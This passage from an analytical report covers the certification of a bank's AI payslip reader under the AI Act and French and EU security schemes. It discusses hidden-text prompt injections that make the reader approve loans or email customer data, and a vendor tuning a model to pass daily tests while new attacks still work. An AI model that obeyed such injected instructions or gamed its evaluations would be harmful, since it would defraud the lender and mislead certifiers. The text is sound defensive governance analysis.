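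Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements, or a change in the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

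The bank could therefore plan some changes from the start, such as rewording instructions within stated limits. The supervisor should reject a plan that covers any future version of the vendor's model, because nobody can assess weights that do not exist yet. The definition is slightly circular, since the bank may have to test a change to find out whether it affects compliance.

A CSPN certificate from ANSSI covers one exact product version and is valid for three years. New versions are not certified by default. ANSSI's maintenance procedure can establish at lower cost whether the old certificate can be extended to a new version, but according to the quality manual, this does not replace a new evaluation. Under the EUCC, the holder analyses the effect of a change, and the certification body decides whether it is minor or major. A major change requires a new evaluation, in which the laboratory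 can reuse earlier results.

A change can thus leave the bank without a valid certificate even if it is too small to trigger Article 43(4). The bank may still use the system lawfully, but it loses any presumption of conformity the certificate gave it.

| Month | Change | Decision on the certificate | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The bank rewrites the reader's instructions to handle a new payslip format | Partial retest | No, if the retest finds no loss of protection |
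| April | The bank adds a daily source of exchange rates for applicants paid in Swiss francs | No action, apart from recording the change | No |
| June | The vendor supplies new model weights | Full evaluation of the behaviour claim and a short check of the design claim | Probably |
| September | The reader gains a tool for emailing applicants about missing pages | Full evaluation | Probably |
| November | A researcher publishes a hidden text that fools the reader | Suspension of the behaviour claim if the text beats the 0.5% limit | Not for the attack, but perhaps for the repair |

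In February, the laboratory runs the same clean and altered payslips with the old and the new instructions. This test is needed because changing a few words can make a language model more likely to act on text in a document. The model, the safeguards and the bank's software have not changed, so a full evaluation would waste most of its 25 days. The laboratory chooses the number of attempts as it did for the first test. If the attacks succeed clearly more often with the new instructions, the bank returns to the old ones.

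The exchange rates in April come from a central bank, and an applicant cannot influence them. Ordinary software loads them and rejects values outside a narrow range, and the language model never sees them. The laboratory would therefore learn nothing from a new round of attacks. It would have to run new attacks if the bank began to import applicants' transactions from their other banks. People who make transfers can write text in the reference line, so a broker could hide an instruction there, and the language model would be reading a new kind of untrusted content.

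The old success rate is little evidence of how the model behaves with June's new weights. The update affects the design claim much less, because the evaluators had already assumed that an attacker controlled the model. They only need to confirm that the tax record still takes priority. A bank that bases most of its protection on design will therefore spend less on certification each time its vendor releases a model.

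September's email tool lets the reader send information out of the bank, although the change looks minor to the bank's staff. A hidden instruction might now make the reader send one customer's details to another. The original security target did not include this threat, so the bank has to write a new one, and the laboratory cannot simply repeat its old tests. The bank could have saved money by releasing the tool and the new weights together, since one full evaluation would then have covered both.

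### Responding to a published attack

In November, the bank should try the published text on a test copy the same day. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts result in a loan, or 3%, six times the permitted rate. The bank stops automatic approvals for applicants without a tax record and has clerks handle those applications. It tells the certification body, which suspends the behaviour claim. If the text had failed, the bank would only have needed to record the test and perhaps try some variations.

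Under the CSPN procedure, a certificate holder has up to one month after a suspension to propose a remedy and up to three months to carry it out. ANSSI then has a month to decide whether the evidence is good enough, so the process can take about five months. ANSSI's newer rules for certified development and production sites are stricter. *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025) gives holders that breach their obligations 30 days to correct the problem and limits suspensions to 42 days.

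Five months is acceptable only if the suspension takes effect immediately and customers are told about it. The scheme should require a temporary safeguard within a day or two and keep the longer deadlines for the permanent repair. The bank can switch to clerks quickly, but a vendor with a hundred customers has to reach all of them, which is a good reason to require a tested warning system before issuing the certificate.

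Under the EUCC, the certificate holder must analyse how a new vulnerability affects the certified product, including the effort an attack would take, and report to the certification body. The holder then proposes a repair and the body reviews the certificate, or withdraws it if no repair is possible. These rules suit a flaw in a login page, where the developer can close a single gap. For a language model, the scheme also has to define what counts as a new vulnerability. A workable definition would be a text whose success rate on a fresh set of payslips exceeds the certified rate. Counting any text that succeeds once would be too strict, because the certificate already allows for a few successes.

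If a new attack affects only some functions of a product certified under Common Criteria, ANSSI lets the certificate holder ask for a narrower certificate that excludes those functions, which is cheaper than repair. This makes sense for a device with several independent uses. If the bank dropped the behaviour claim, however, its certificate would still be true for most applicants but would not cover those most at risk. The certification body should allow this only if the first page of the certificate states which applicants are excluded.

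Publicly suspending a certificate can alert criminals to a flaw, though this matters less after a public attack, when the flaw is already largely known. If the bank finds the flaw itself, it should add the temporary safeguard first, and the certification body can announce the suspension a few days later.

### Fixed-version and continuous certificates

With a fixed-version certificate, a buyer knows which version the laboratory examined, and a second laboratory can repeat the work on it. But each new version is uncertified until its evaluation ends, and a CSPN evaluation takes eight weeks. If the vendor replaces its model every 26 weeks and the laboratory starts on the day of each release, the version in use has a certificate for 18 of the 26 weeks. If the vendor replaces the model every eight weeks, each certificate arrives when its version is being replaced.

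The bank can avoid the gap by keeping the old model until the new one has its certificate. But it then gets the update eight weeks late, and may go without an important security repair in the meantime. If every change puts the certificate at risk, the holder may delay updates to protect it, which can make the product less safe. The scheme should therefore allow urgent repairs immediately, with a provisional status and a date for the retest.

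Under continuous certification, software repeats the tests after every change, or even every day, and updates the certificate's status. CORDIS's *Certification des TIC optimisée par l'IA* describes the EU-funded CERTIFAI project, which aims to build an open software framework that uses AI to assess products continuously and recertify them throughout their lives. The project is based on the view that conventional assessment is a costly one-time exercise, poorly suited to products that change often.

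CERTIFAI uses AI to help certify information technology in general, so it does not include a method for attacking document readers. A laboratory could still benefit from a tool that detected each new version, collected the evidence and identified which tests to repeat. The harder part, a supply of new attacks on AI systems, remains to be built.

Continuous tests can quickly show that an update has made a system worse, but they are much less useful for detecting weaknesses to attacks missing from the test collection. A vendor that receives results every day can adjust its model until it passes, and the system may keep passing while a broker uses a new attack. The scheme would have to keep many of the attacks secret, replace them regularly and have specialists attack the system from time to time.

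Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5% and software makes 100 independent attempts every night. If three or more successes suspend the certificate, it will be suspended by chance on about 1.4% of nights, or five times a year. The same threshold has an 88% chance of detecting a rise to 5% on the first night, so it is useful as an alarm, but it is too prone to false alarms to justify suspension by itself. An alarm should start a larger test the same night, and a person should read the successful attempts before the certificate's status changes.

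The test software needs regular access to a copy of the system, which creates another risk. An intruder who took over the software might learn about weaknesses in every certified product, or feed it false results. The bank could also connect it to a copy that no longer matched the live service, so the certification body would have to check the connection without warning.

The bank can keep its design claim on a fixed-version certificate until it changes the relevant software. The behaviour claim could expire after three months unless the nightly tests are satisfactory and a specialist has tried new attacks during that time. This arrangement costs more than a single three-year certificate, so a small lender might prefer to send every applicant without a tax record to a clerk.
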